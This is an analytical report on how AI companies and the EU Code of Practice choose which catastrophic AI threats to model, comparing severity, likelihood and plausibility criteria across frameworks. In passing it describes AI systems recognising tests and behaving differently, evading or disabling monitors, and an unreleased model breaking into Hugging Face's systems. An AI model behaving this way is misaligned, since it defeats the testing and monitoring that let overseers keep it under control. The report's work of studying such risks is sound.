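# Severity and probability in choosing which AI threats to model

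## What threat triage is and what setting probability aside can mean

Threat triage is the initial choice of which possible harms from an AI system to analyze in detail. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems, need it because a single system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on its own. Each of those abilities could cause harm in more ways than a safety team could study closely, so the team picks a few. The major developers tend to pick the same ones, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists as help with building biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

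How to choose which threats to model is much less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, names prioritising among the diverse risks of general-purpose AI as a key challenge for policymakers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from November of that year, still calls for "clearer identification, assessment and prioritization". One proposal is to choose threats by severity alone, meaning how bad the harm would be, and consider likelihood only afterwards. Critics answer that a team which ignores likelihood will spend scarce effort on far-fetched disasters. People can mean quite different things by "ignoring likelihood", and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning they have in mind.

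### Where triage sits in the sequence

A threat scenario describes a sequence of events in which an AI system contributes to a harm. For example, a criminal group uses a model to break into the control software of a power grid, and a region loses power for two weeks. A threat model is much more detailed and specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI system adds.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the work involved in modelling a threat. Analysts break an attack into successive steps and write down what they assume about the attacker's skills and tools. They look for the steps where attackers now get stuck and where AI help would matter most, and they may tie each threat to a particular test of the model. They have to keep revising all of this because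 attackers change their methods. This workload probably explains why companies model threats in only a handful of areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that nine of them monitor only two to four areas of risk.

Roughly, a developer identifies threats, chooses which to model, models them, tests its AI system for the abilities that the threat models point to, adds safeguards, and decides whether to release the system. Triage is the choice of which threats to model. Standard risk management divides the process differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and puts the estimate of likelihood in the analysis stage. *Overview of Risk Assessment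 and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise puts identification first and the analysis of likelihood and severity second. Neither scheme has a separate stage for choosing what to analyse. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies do not explain why they prioritised some risks and left out others, and the lack of such a stage may be one reason.

Developers need to choose threats before testing a model because a test has to measure something in particular. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes threat modelling as the way to learn which capabilities could serve as a proxy for a raised risk of severe harm. Developers can write tests for those capabilities only after identifying them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also starts with catastrophic outcomes, then moves to threat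 scenarios and the capabilities that would enable them.

Developers also face time pressure, because they have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma." A company can learn from early accidents with most products, but they argue that it cannot wait for a severe harm to happen before preparing for it.

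In practice, analysts don't always follow these steps in order. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), they may start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start from what models can already do and project how that could go wrong, and good threat modelling usually combines the two. So a surprising test result on one model can add a new threat to the list for the next, and analysts then repeat the triage.

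### A path to harm and the odds of harm

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Analysts measure it in deaths or money, and sometimes by whether anyone could undo the damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens in a stated period. The period matters because a one-in-a-hundred chance per year comes to nearly one in ten over a decade. Statisticians use the word "likelihood" in a narrower sense, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that in risk management it is a synonym for probability.

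Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies state how much expected harm they are willing to tolerate per unit of time, for example less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year.

Now take the attack on the power grid, with invented numbers. For people to die, four things have to happen:

- the AI system is able to find an unknown flaw in the control software;
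- a criminal group tries to use it for that purpose within the year;
- the intrusion gets past the grid operator's defences;
- the blackout lasts long enough to kill 2,000 people.

Every step in this chain is possible, so a causal path exists. Suppose an optimistic analyst gives the steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001

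That is one chance in 10,000 per year. A more pessimistic colleague rates the AI system and the attackers as more capable and the operator as less capable, and gives the steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.015, or 1.5% per year. The two analysts agree on which steps make up the path, but their likelihoods differ by a factor of 150. Their estimates of expected harm are 0.2 and 30 deaths a year.

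Showing that a causal path to a harm exists establishes only that none of the factors in its probability is zero. People can agree on the path and still disagree about how large the product of those factors is, and so about how likely the harm is. The same distinction applies to the debate on human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, notes that AI researchers in surveys call extinction a plausible outcome. The article argues that killing everyone would not be that easy, and it and the surveyed researchers can both be right.

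A plausibility test is a yes-or-no check on whether someone can describe a causal route to the harm, with no number attached. OpenAI uses "plausible" in this sense, and the Frontier Model Forum says explicitly that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur. Other writers use the word less strictly. Shah and colleagues say that threat modelling should describe the "most plausible pathways to harm", which makes plausibility a matter of degree and hard to distinguish from a rough likelihood. A team that rejects a scenario as "implausible" because it doubts that any criminal would bother has made a probability judgement, even though it hasn't written down a number.

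The last term is conditional likelihood, the probability of the harm given that a model has a certain capability and certain safeguards. If tests later show that the AI system can find such flaws, the first factor in the optimistic analyst's estimate rises from 0.1 to 1, and the likelihood of the deaths rises tenfold, to one in 1,000 per year. If the developer then adds monitoring that stops nine in ten such attacks, the likelihood falls back to one in 10,000. The developer needs an estimate like this to decide whether to release the model. At triage the team can only guess at it, because nobody has yet run the tests or built the monitoring.

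Developers sometimes act on possibility even after testing. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. That finding does not establish how probable it was that Astra had those capabilities, let alone how probable an attack was.

### Four rules for choosing

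A team with a long list of scenarios could screen it in at least four ways.

1. Severity-only screening: pick the threats with the worst outcomes, with no test of plausibility or likelihood.
2. Severity after a plausibility test: drop any threat for which nobody can describe a causal path, then pick the worst of the rest.
3. Severity after a probability cut-off: drop every threat whose likelihood falls below a fixed level, however severe it is, then pick the worst of the rest.
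4. Ranking by expected harm: multiply each threat's severity by its likelihood and pick the largest products.

Taken literally, severity-only screening would rank a story in which an AI system knocks the Moon out of its orbit above a pandemic, because the rule doesn't require any account of how the system would do it. The rule is on the list mainly because "severity alone" is also an easy label for the milder rule that comes next. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report shows how the two can be confused. It says threat modelling "typically begins by identifying the most severe potential outcomes", but analysts then have to turn these into concrete scenarios with plausible lines of attack.

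The blackout shows how the plausibility test differs from the two rules that use numbers. Both analysts agree on the path to the blackout, so it passes the test for both. With a cut-off at one in 1,000 per year, the optimist drops it and the pessimist keeps it. In a ranking by expected harm, it could land near the top or the bottom, depending on whose estimate the team uses. A plausibility test lets the team avoid that disagreement, but it treats two equally severe threats the same even if one is a hundred times as likely as the other.

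Some people in AI safety advocate ranking threats by expected harm. One of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues use to grade companies is that they give every scenario a severity and a probability, in words or numbers, and prioritise the scenarios that are most severe and probable together. The probability should be a best estimate of what would happen if the company took no precautions, so it is itself a conditional likelihood. None of the twelve companies publishes such scores. To score every scenario, a team must first think through each one at least roughly, so it has to do a little threat modelling on everything to decide what to model properly. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how long the list is and how rough the scores may be.

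### Postponing the estimate and never making it

A developer can set probability aside by choosing which threats to model before estimating how likely they are, or by never estimating their likelihood.

OpenAI's procedure is a clear case of postponing probability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company first decides which capabilities to track, using criteria that include severity and a causal path but not probability. Much later, when it judges its safeguards, it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur in the context of deployment". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

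Never estimating probability is a far more radical position, and it is hard to see how a developer could follow it. Almost any capable model has some conceivable path to severe harm. Without at least a rough judgment, in words, of how likely that harm is, the company could not say when its safeguards were good enough and would have to release everything or nothing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and advise companies to base decisions mainly on what their models can do. But they would still use the estimates to help set the levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

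So the dispute is over whether a developer can sensibly choose its threats before asking how likely they are. Shah and colleagues partly support doing so. They want to anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely", but they also defer "even more speculative risks" to future research and give priority to risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise.

A team postpones estimating probability only for the threats that survive triage. If it drops a threat at the start, it won't estimate that threat's likelihood later unless the threat comes back in another round. A severity-first rule drops the milder harms, including some that may be very common. Other parts of the company may well deal with those, since many developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, keep broader risk policies alongside the ones for extreme risks.

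### Missed threats and wasted models

A team can make two errors in triage. It can drop a threat that it should have modelled (a missed threat), or it can build a threat model for a threat that did not merit one (a wasted model). The Frontier Model Forum addresses both errors when it tells developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without "becoming overly speculative".

With unlimited staff, a team could avoid misses by modelling everything and putting up with the waste. A fixed budget takes that way out. Suppose a team can build five threat models a year and eight threats on its list merit one. If it chooses perfectly, it still misses three. If two of its five models go to threats that did not merit them, it misses five. In general, for a team that builds *B* models, of which *W* are wasted, when *M* threats merit one:

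missed threats = *M* − (*B* − *W*) = (*M* − *B*) + *W*

Every wasted model means one more missed threat. A team that includes wilder scenarios out of caution may therefore leave out more plausible ones. A team that demands firm evidence of likelihood, and fills its five places with well-documented threats of little consequence, may likewise miss more serious ones.

The two errors are equal in number here, but they need not be equally serious. A wasted model takes some weeks of expert time. After a miss, the developer may have no test for the dangerous capability and no safeguard against it. Both errors are also hard to count afterward. A severe threat that never comes about may still have been worth modeling, just as fire insurance can be worth having in a year without a fire.

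## How AI companies' frameworks choose threats

OpenAI and Meta come close to choosing threats by severity from among those that pass a plausibility test. They require a very severe harm and a described causal path to it, but not an estimate of its likelihood. Anthropic comes closest to ranking threats by expected harm. Google also considers likelihood when it first chooses threats, but explains far less than Anthropic about how. None of the four screens by severity alone, and none publishes a probability below which it drops a threat. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also apply tests that concern neither severity nor likelihood, and these tests decide some of the hardest cases.

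The companies set out these rules in safety frameworks, their published policies on the most severe risks. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also in its second version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Anthropic explains its choice of threats in separate Risk Reports, the first of which came out in February 2026.

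OpenAI's text is the oldest and will soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. Before that announcement, OpenAI had found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security during training but contains no new criteria for choosing threats. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that in September the company was still judging Astra by version 2's definition of a critical cyber capability.

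| Company | How bad the harm must be | Does likelihood count in the first choice? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not as a criterion | Severity after a plausibility test |
| Meta | Large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible; no figures | Not as a criterion | Severity after a plausibility test |
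| Google | "Severe", with a lower tier for "significant" harm; no figures | Yes, in words | Ranking by expected harm, loosely |
| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and the like | Yes, sometimes with rough estimates | Ranking by expected harm, among catastrophic threats |

### A causal path is enough for OpenAI and Meta

When OpenAI "tracks" a capability, it measures that capability in each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. It does so if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

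- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm that frontier AI enables.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above the company's bar.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost.
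- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI credits an earlier version of Meta's framework as a partial source for this list, and Meta's own four criteria are nearly the same. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability but includes it in "plausible", which requires an identifiable causal pathway and at least one threat scenario along it that the company can simulate. A threat with a clear causal pathway would therefore count as implausible if nobody could work out how to simulate it. This is an unusual use of the word, because it doesn't refer to how likely the harm is.

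Neither definition of "plausible" includes a probability. The blackout would pass OpenAI's plausibility test whichever analyst was right about the odds. It would probably pass the severity test too, since 2,000 deaths is in the thousands.

Likelihood may still affect the choice without being stated. OpenAI applies its criteria within what it calls a holistic risk assessment, and it considers tracking or researching a capability only if it finds "a real risk of severe harm". It doesn't say what makes a risk real. A team that found a scenario far-fetched could drop it here without writing down a probability or even noticing that it had judged one. OpenAI also uses "plausible" more loosely elsewhere in the same document, to describe a degree of likelihood rather than whether a causal pathway exists. The framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold.

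Severity partly determines how much attention a listed threat gets. OpenAI plans safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons but prioritizes testing biological capabilities, because a biological attack could do more damage. It doesn't compare how likely the two kinds of attack are.

Meta considers likelihood again near the end of its process. It places a model in its highest risk tier if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. This includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot characterise or bound. Meta can model a threat without knowing how likely the harm is, but that uncertainty can later be a reason to hold the AI model back.

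### How bad is bad enough

The severity bar removes a great many threats before anyone discusses likelihood, and the companies set it at very different heights.

OpenAI is the only one of the four companies that gives figures for its general threshold. It says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to other safety work. Meta's threshold is "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, but some of its scenarios seem much milder. Its list of cyber outcomes includes large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from automated scams, including those in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust. Under OpenAI's threshold, scams would have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to qualify. Meta gives no sum, so an outsider can't tell whether its threshold is lower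 or only less precise.

Anthropic sets the highest threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its threshold is consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. An attack that killed 5,000 people would easily meet OpenAI's threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's threshold for these weapons.

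Google gives no figures either, but in April 2026 it added a tier of capability levels at which a model could cause significant harm, below its existing tier for severe harm. So far the new tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of automated AI research and misaligned models (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend). Google applies lighter safeguards at this tier. Having two tiers reduces the downside of setting a high threshold for severe harm, because a threat that falls just below the threshold can still get a threat model.

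### Tests that are about neither severity nor likelihood

A threat can be both severe and likely and still fail OpenAI's criteria.

Requiring threats to be "measurable" excludes those that nobody knows how to test for. This is practical, since a company can't use a threat model that leads to no test to determine when its AI system has become dangerous. But whether a test exists depends on the state of the science, and often on who has access to the right laboratory or to classified information, not on whether the harm will happen. Anthropic makes a similar choice in its policy on automated research, which covers AI that could take over the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests only whether AI can automate AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

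Whether a harm is "net new" depends on what people can already do without AI. Everyday fraud is almost certain to occur, but it doesn't count as net new unless AI makes it larger, cheaper or available to new kinds of criminals. Harms that already happen have the best records, so a company that excludes them also excludes the threats whose likelihood it could estimate most reliably. The remaining threats have little or no history. OpenAI accepts this and notes that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

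Meta's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion rules out harms that build up slowly and that society could still repair. Meta acknowledges that this excludes some catastrophic harms, and says it deals with them through other safety processes.

OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It still forbids the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. It doesn't claim that manipulation is unlikely, which would be hard to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness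 Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

Google looked at much the same facts and kept harmful manipulation on its list, with the label "exploratory". It notes that the harm would unfold slowly and that society could defend itself, and it concludes that very costly security measures aren't worthwhile. So the speed of the harm affects how much protection Google recommends, whereas at OpenAI it helps to decide whether the company tracks the threat at all. Google's way keeps more threats in view but costs more, because somebody has to maintain a threat model and a set of tests for manipulation. (The subject has since returned at OpenAI by another route: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to match new legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.)

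### Meta's shortcut for loss of control

Loss of control is hard to fit into any of these schemes. Meta defines it as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could do a lot in the real world, with no workable way to regain it. The possible results are about as severe as anything on a company's list, but nobody can describe them in much detail. A rule that requires a description of the harm and the path to it might therefore exclude this threat.

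Meta tracks two failures that would come before a disaster, rather than listing the disasters that might follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable. In the first, the company can no longer evaluate whether an AI system is safe before deploying it, for example because new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or because the system recognises a test and behaves differently during it. In the second, the company can no longer monitor a system in operation, perhaps because the system disables or evades its monitors. Meta chose these two because it found, through threat modelling, that many routes to loss of control involve the same few failures.

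This makes good sense as a way of deciding what to test. If every route to a disaster passes through a failure of control, then the disaster can't be more likely than that failure:

P(disaster) = P(control fails) × P(disaster, given that control has failed)

A company that keeps the first factor small keeps the product small, whatever the second factor is. (Meta claims only that many routes pass through these failures, so the bound doesn't cover the rest.)

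Meta makes a strong assumption about the second factor. In a footnote, it assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system stops performing as intended, which in effect sets the probability at 1. That seems too high for most imaginable monitoring failures, because companies fairly often lose track of what their software is doing without any catastrophe. The assumption is easier to defend as a rule for choosing what to study. Without some such assumption, the threat would fail Meta's own plausibility test because its worst outcomes are hard to describe, rather than because anyone had shown them to be improbable.

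OpenAI treats self-improvement similarly. It tracks the danger of a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities, and describes the consequences only as severely harmful and hard to predict. For both companies, "a causal path to severe harm" therefore sometimes means a path to a point beyond which they expect severe harm.

### Anthropic and Google consider likelihood from the start

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must state the criteria by which the company chose its threat models. This rule is useful because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies don't state their criteria. However, the policy also requires every report to cover, at a minimum, chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic can use its published criteria to explain these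 choices or add other threats, but it can't drop a required threat without changing the policy.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives the criteria in an appendix. The company looks for:

- high potential damages combined with a high likelihood of those damages;
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create;
- scenarios that survive a comparison with history;
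- some additional factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to get early warning.

A footnote explains the combination of damage and likelihood as "expected" damages. For each harm that could result from a threat, the company multiplies the probability by the size, and then adds up the results:

expected damages = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + p₃ × d₃ + …

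Adding up the expected harm from each outcome matters because one threat can end in many ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted biological terrorism has a 1% chance per year of killing 1,000 people and a 0.01% chance of killing a million. The smaller attack contributes 10 expected deaths a year, and the larger one contributes 100 even though it is a hundred times less likely. A team that ranks threats by expected harm will therefore neglect rare disasters only if it looks just at the typical outcome or treats a very small probability as zero.

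Anthropic says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and at other times reasons informally about which threats probably combine high likelihood with high damage. This takes much less work than scoring every scenario, but it is also much harder for an outsider to check.

Anthropic considers likelihood a second time when it compares threats with history. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is in tension with OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which excludes harms that people can already cause. A threat with no precedent can therefore meet OpenAI's criterion but get low priority from Anthropic. Biological terrorism stays near the top of Anthropic's list only because of the exception for patterns that AI could change. Very few groups have ever tried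 to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, but the company thinks AI could remove the shortage of expertise that has held attackers back.

The harder it would be to see a threat coming and respond in time, the more Anthropic thinks it should focus on prevention. A threat that would give little warning can therefore rank above others that are just as likely and severe.

Google says less about how it chooses threats. It sets its critical capability levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and determining the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. The broader areas it covers are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research together with misalignment. It picks these because its early research suggests that significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise" there.

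Google seems to first ask whether a harm would be severe enough and then pick the areas where such harms are most probable. Of the four rules, this is closest to ranking by expected harm, though it isn't an exact match. Some of Google's definitions also refer to expected harm. For instance, a model reaches the critical level for cyber when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". But Google publishes no estimates and doesn't say which areas it rejected, so "most likely" may mean little more than that its experts worry about these areas most.

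Google considers likelihood again when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Reviewers may consider how often people have attempted similar misuse and how likely they are to get around the safeguards. This is an estimate of conditional likelihood, like OpenAI's assessment at the same stage, but Google has already made one rough judgement of the same kind.

Google picks its risk areas by likelihood, but for misalignment, where it has little basis for an estimate, it uses a weaker test based on possibility. A model reaches the relevant level when it is so good at understanding its situation and avoiding oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

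### Nuclear weapons at OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't track nuclear and radiological threats, which it moved into its Research Categories in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. This middle group is for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for tracking. OpenAI studies them and may start tracking them later. Its choice therefore depends on more than severity and plausibility. If a team used those two tests alone, nuclear weapons would surely be near the top of its list, because they are extremely destructive and it is easy to describe how an AI system could help someone build one.

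It gives several reasons. The knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs fissile material, special equipment and a way to deliver the bomb, all of which are hard to get. Legal controls on information and equipment also prevent anyone from fully studying the problem outside a classified setting.

OpenAI doesn't say which of its criteria the nuclear threat fails. The point about classified research is about measurability, because a company can't test whether its model's answers are correct if it isn't allowed to know the correct answers. The point about fissile material is about likelihood, which isn't among OpenAI's five criteria. Needing the material makes one step in the causal path improbable but not impossible, since states and conceivably a well-funded group could get it. One could also read this as a point about AI's contribution, because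 a chatbot can explain bomb design but can't supply enriched uranium.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on which reason does the work. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 0.1% chance per year of obtaining enough material, and that a group with material has a 5% chance of building and using a weapon. If AI help raises the 5% to 50%, then

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one chance in 2,000 per year. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is 50 deaths a year. That is more than even the pessimistic analyst's figure for the blackout, which was 30. A team that ranked threats by expected harm would therefore put the nuclear threat above the blackout. A team that chose by severity after a plausibility test would do the same. Only a probability cut-off, for example at one in 1,000, would remove it. With these numbers the scarcity of fissile material is a poor reason for dropping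 the threat unless a company believes in cut-offs, and the better defence of OpenAI's decision is that it can't measure the capability by itself.

The decision also has less effect than it may seem to, because OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. Within the research category, it gives nuclear threats priority over radiological ones because it expects them to be much more severe, and it plans to work with the US government on assessing them. But OpenAI has not defined a level of nuclear capability at which it must add safeguards before releasing a model. Google has defined such a level, because its category for weapons of mass destruction includes nuclear weapons.

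### Cyberattacks at Anthropic

Cyberattacks are clearly likely, so the case for including them depends on whether the harm is severe enough. OpenAI, Google and Meta all include cyber among their main areas. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has three core threat models, none of them cyber. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

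Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission of cyber odd. He took the argument for leaving it out to be that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with it anyway. The argument for leaving it out fits the company's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at around the level of threats to human existence or to global systems. It also fits the general reason in Anthropic's February report for keeping the list short. The company thinks close work on a few risks will produce better safeguards, many of them useful elsewhere, than "spreading ourselves thin" over a larger number.

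The argument fits less well with Anthropic's stated preference for threats with high expected damages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-assisted cyberattacks have a 50% chance of causing $20 billion in extra damage in a year, and that an AI-assisted pandemic has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion.

cyber: 0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion

pandemic: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Cyber has twice the expected damages, so it ranks lower only if the team first removes every threat below a certain severity and then ranks the rest. Anthropic therefore seems to rank threats by expected harm only after they pass a severity test. A reader of the appendix alone could easily miss this, because the appendix combines damage and likelihood in a way that might let more of one make up for less of the other.

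Some evidence suggests that most AI-assisted cyber harm comes from many moderate incidents rather than one catastrophe. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that attackers who use AI to work faster and more widely at every stage of an attack are a greater danger than AI that mass-produces ways of breaking into software. This harm is already happening, and it can add up to a great deal even if no single attack destabilises the world.

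OpenAI, however, warns that an AI system able to break into almost any software could lead to catastrophe if someone used it against military or industrial systems. The case for leaving cyber out is weakest where it judges the threat "on its own", because cyber can also increase other risks. OpenAI points out that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken its defences against every other risk. A thief who stole a model could also remove its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's own criteria give extra weight to a threat if work on it would help with other priority threats, and cyber looks like the clearest example.

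Anthropic has also acted on cyber threats in practice. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, describes how the company held a model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The company later released Fable 5 with broader filters against misuse, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, remained open only to invited users. In the August report itself, cyber is one of the abilities Anthropic uses to judge whether an outsider has successfully copied a model by training on its answers.

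So the company was willing to delay a product even without a core threat model for cyber. But Anthropic's policy guarantees less for cyber than for the core threats. For each core threat, it requires a published analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards. It also calls for a new analysis between reports when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those for which it has already analysed the core threats. For cyber, Anthropic can decide whether to do either analysis.

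OpenAI, which tracks cyber as a category, had defined a critical level of cyber capability in advance and promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it found in August that Astra might have reached that level, it tightened its monitoring of the model and kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. It let some training and evaluation of Astra continue under the new controls. Outsiders could compare these actions with OpenAI's earlier promise, but they have no similar basis for judging Anthropic's decisions on cyber.

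### Choosing the categories before modelling the threats

In their December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues found that no company publishes severity and probability scores for its scenarios. They also criticized OpenAI for building its threat models only after choosing its categories. If modelling a threat is how a company learns whether it is serious, a company that works in this order may never discover serious threats outside the categories it chose.

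In its framework, OpenAI promises to develop and maintain a threat model "for each Tracked Category". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves these threat models. OpenAI makes no such promise for threats it neither tracks nor researches.

The complaint is too strong if it means that OpenAI does no modelling beforehand, because nobody can tell whether a threat is "plausible" and "severe" without at least sketching how the harm would come about. For the Research Categories, OpenAI also promises to develop threat models further before it decides whether to track them. Stelling and colleagues can fairly ask a company to publish the sketches that led it to reject a threat, because a bad sketch at that stage can lead it to miss a threat.

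Meta leaves more room for discovery. It holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios, and it draws on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. It applies its criteria only after the experts have explored the threats, though the criteria still exclude a good deal.

OpenAI's handling of autonomous AI shows why the order matters. In version 2, it split up an older category called Model Autonomy, tracking self-improvement but moving two other parts into research because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". One of these was long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. About sixteen months later, the company disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the company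 was already tracking the cyber skills involved. But it came close to what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, and the immaturity of the threat model had not meant that such behaviour was unlikely or far off.

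## What laws and codes require when risks are identified

An AI company that signs the European Union's code of practice must model four categories of risk, however unlikely it thinks they are, and estimates their probability only later. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are looser. They cover risks that are "foreseeable and material" and could do at least a set amount of damage, but their rules for company frameworks don't require a probability estimate.

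### The EU Code, step by step

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". In practice these are the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model is among them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the code's part on systemic risk, along with a statement by the chairs of that part. They assumed while drafting it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

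Before a company puts such a model on the market, it has to:

1. compile a list of risks that the model could cause and that might be systemic (Measure 2.1);
2. decide which of them are systemic by analysing their characteristics and sources (also Measure 2.1);
3. add four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (also Measure 2.1);
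4. develop scenarios for every risk it has identified (Measure 2.2);
5. gather evidence, test the model and work out the pathways by which each risk could lead to harm (Measures 3.1 to 3.3);
6. estimate how probable and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4).

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Gathering evidence, testing, modelling and estimating may overlap, and the company may have to repeat them.

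Triage under the Code therefore happens at identification. Once a risk is on the list, the company has to model it, and it has discretion only over how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. (The Code's term is "risk modelling", which its glossary treats as more or less the same thing as threat modelling.)

The company starts its first list from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples range from major accidents to loss of privacy and animal welfare. The company must also consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body it reports to.

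To count as systemic, a risk on this list must have three characteristics. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must also be able to spread at scale, from the model to the many products and businesses that depend on it. Like OpenAI's "net new" criterion, the capabilities requirement excludes common harms that much weaker models could cause just as well.

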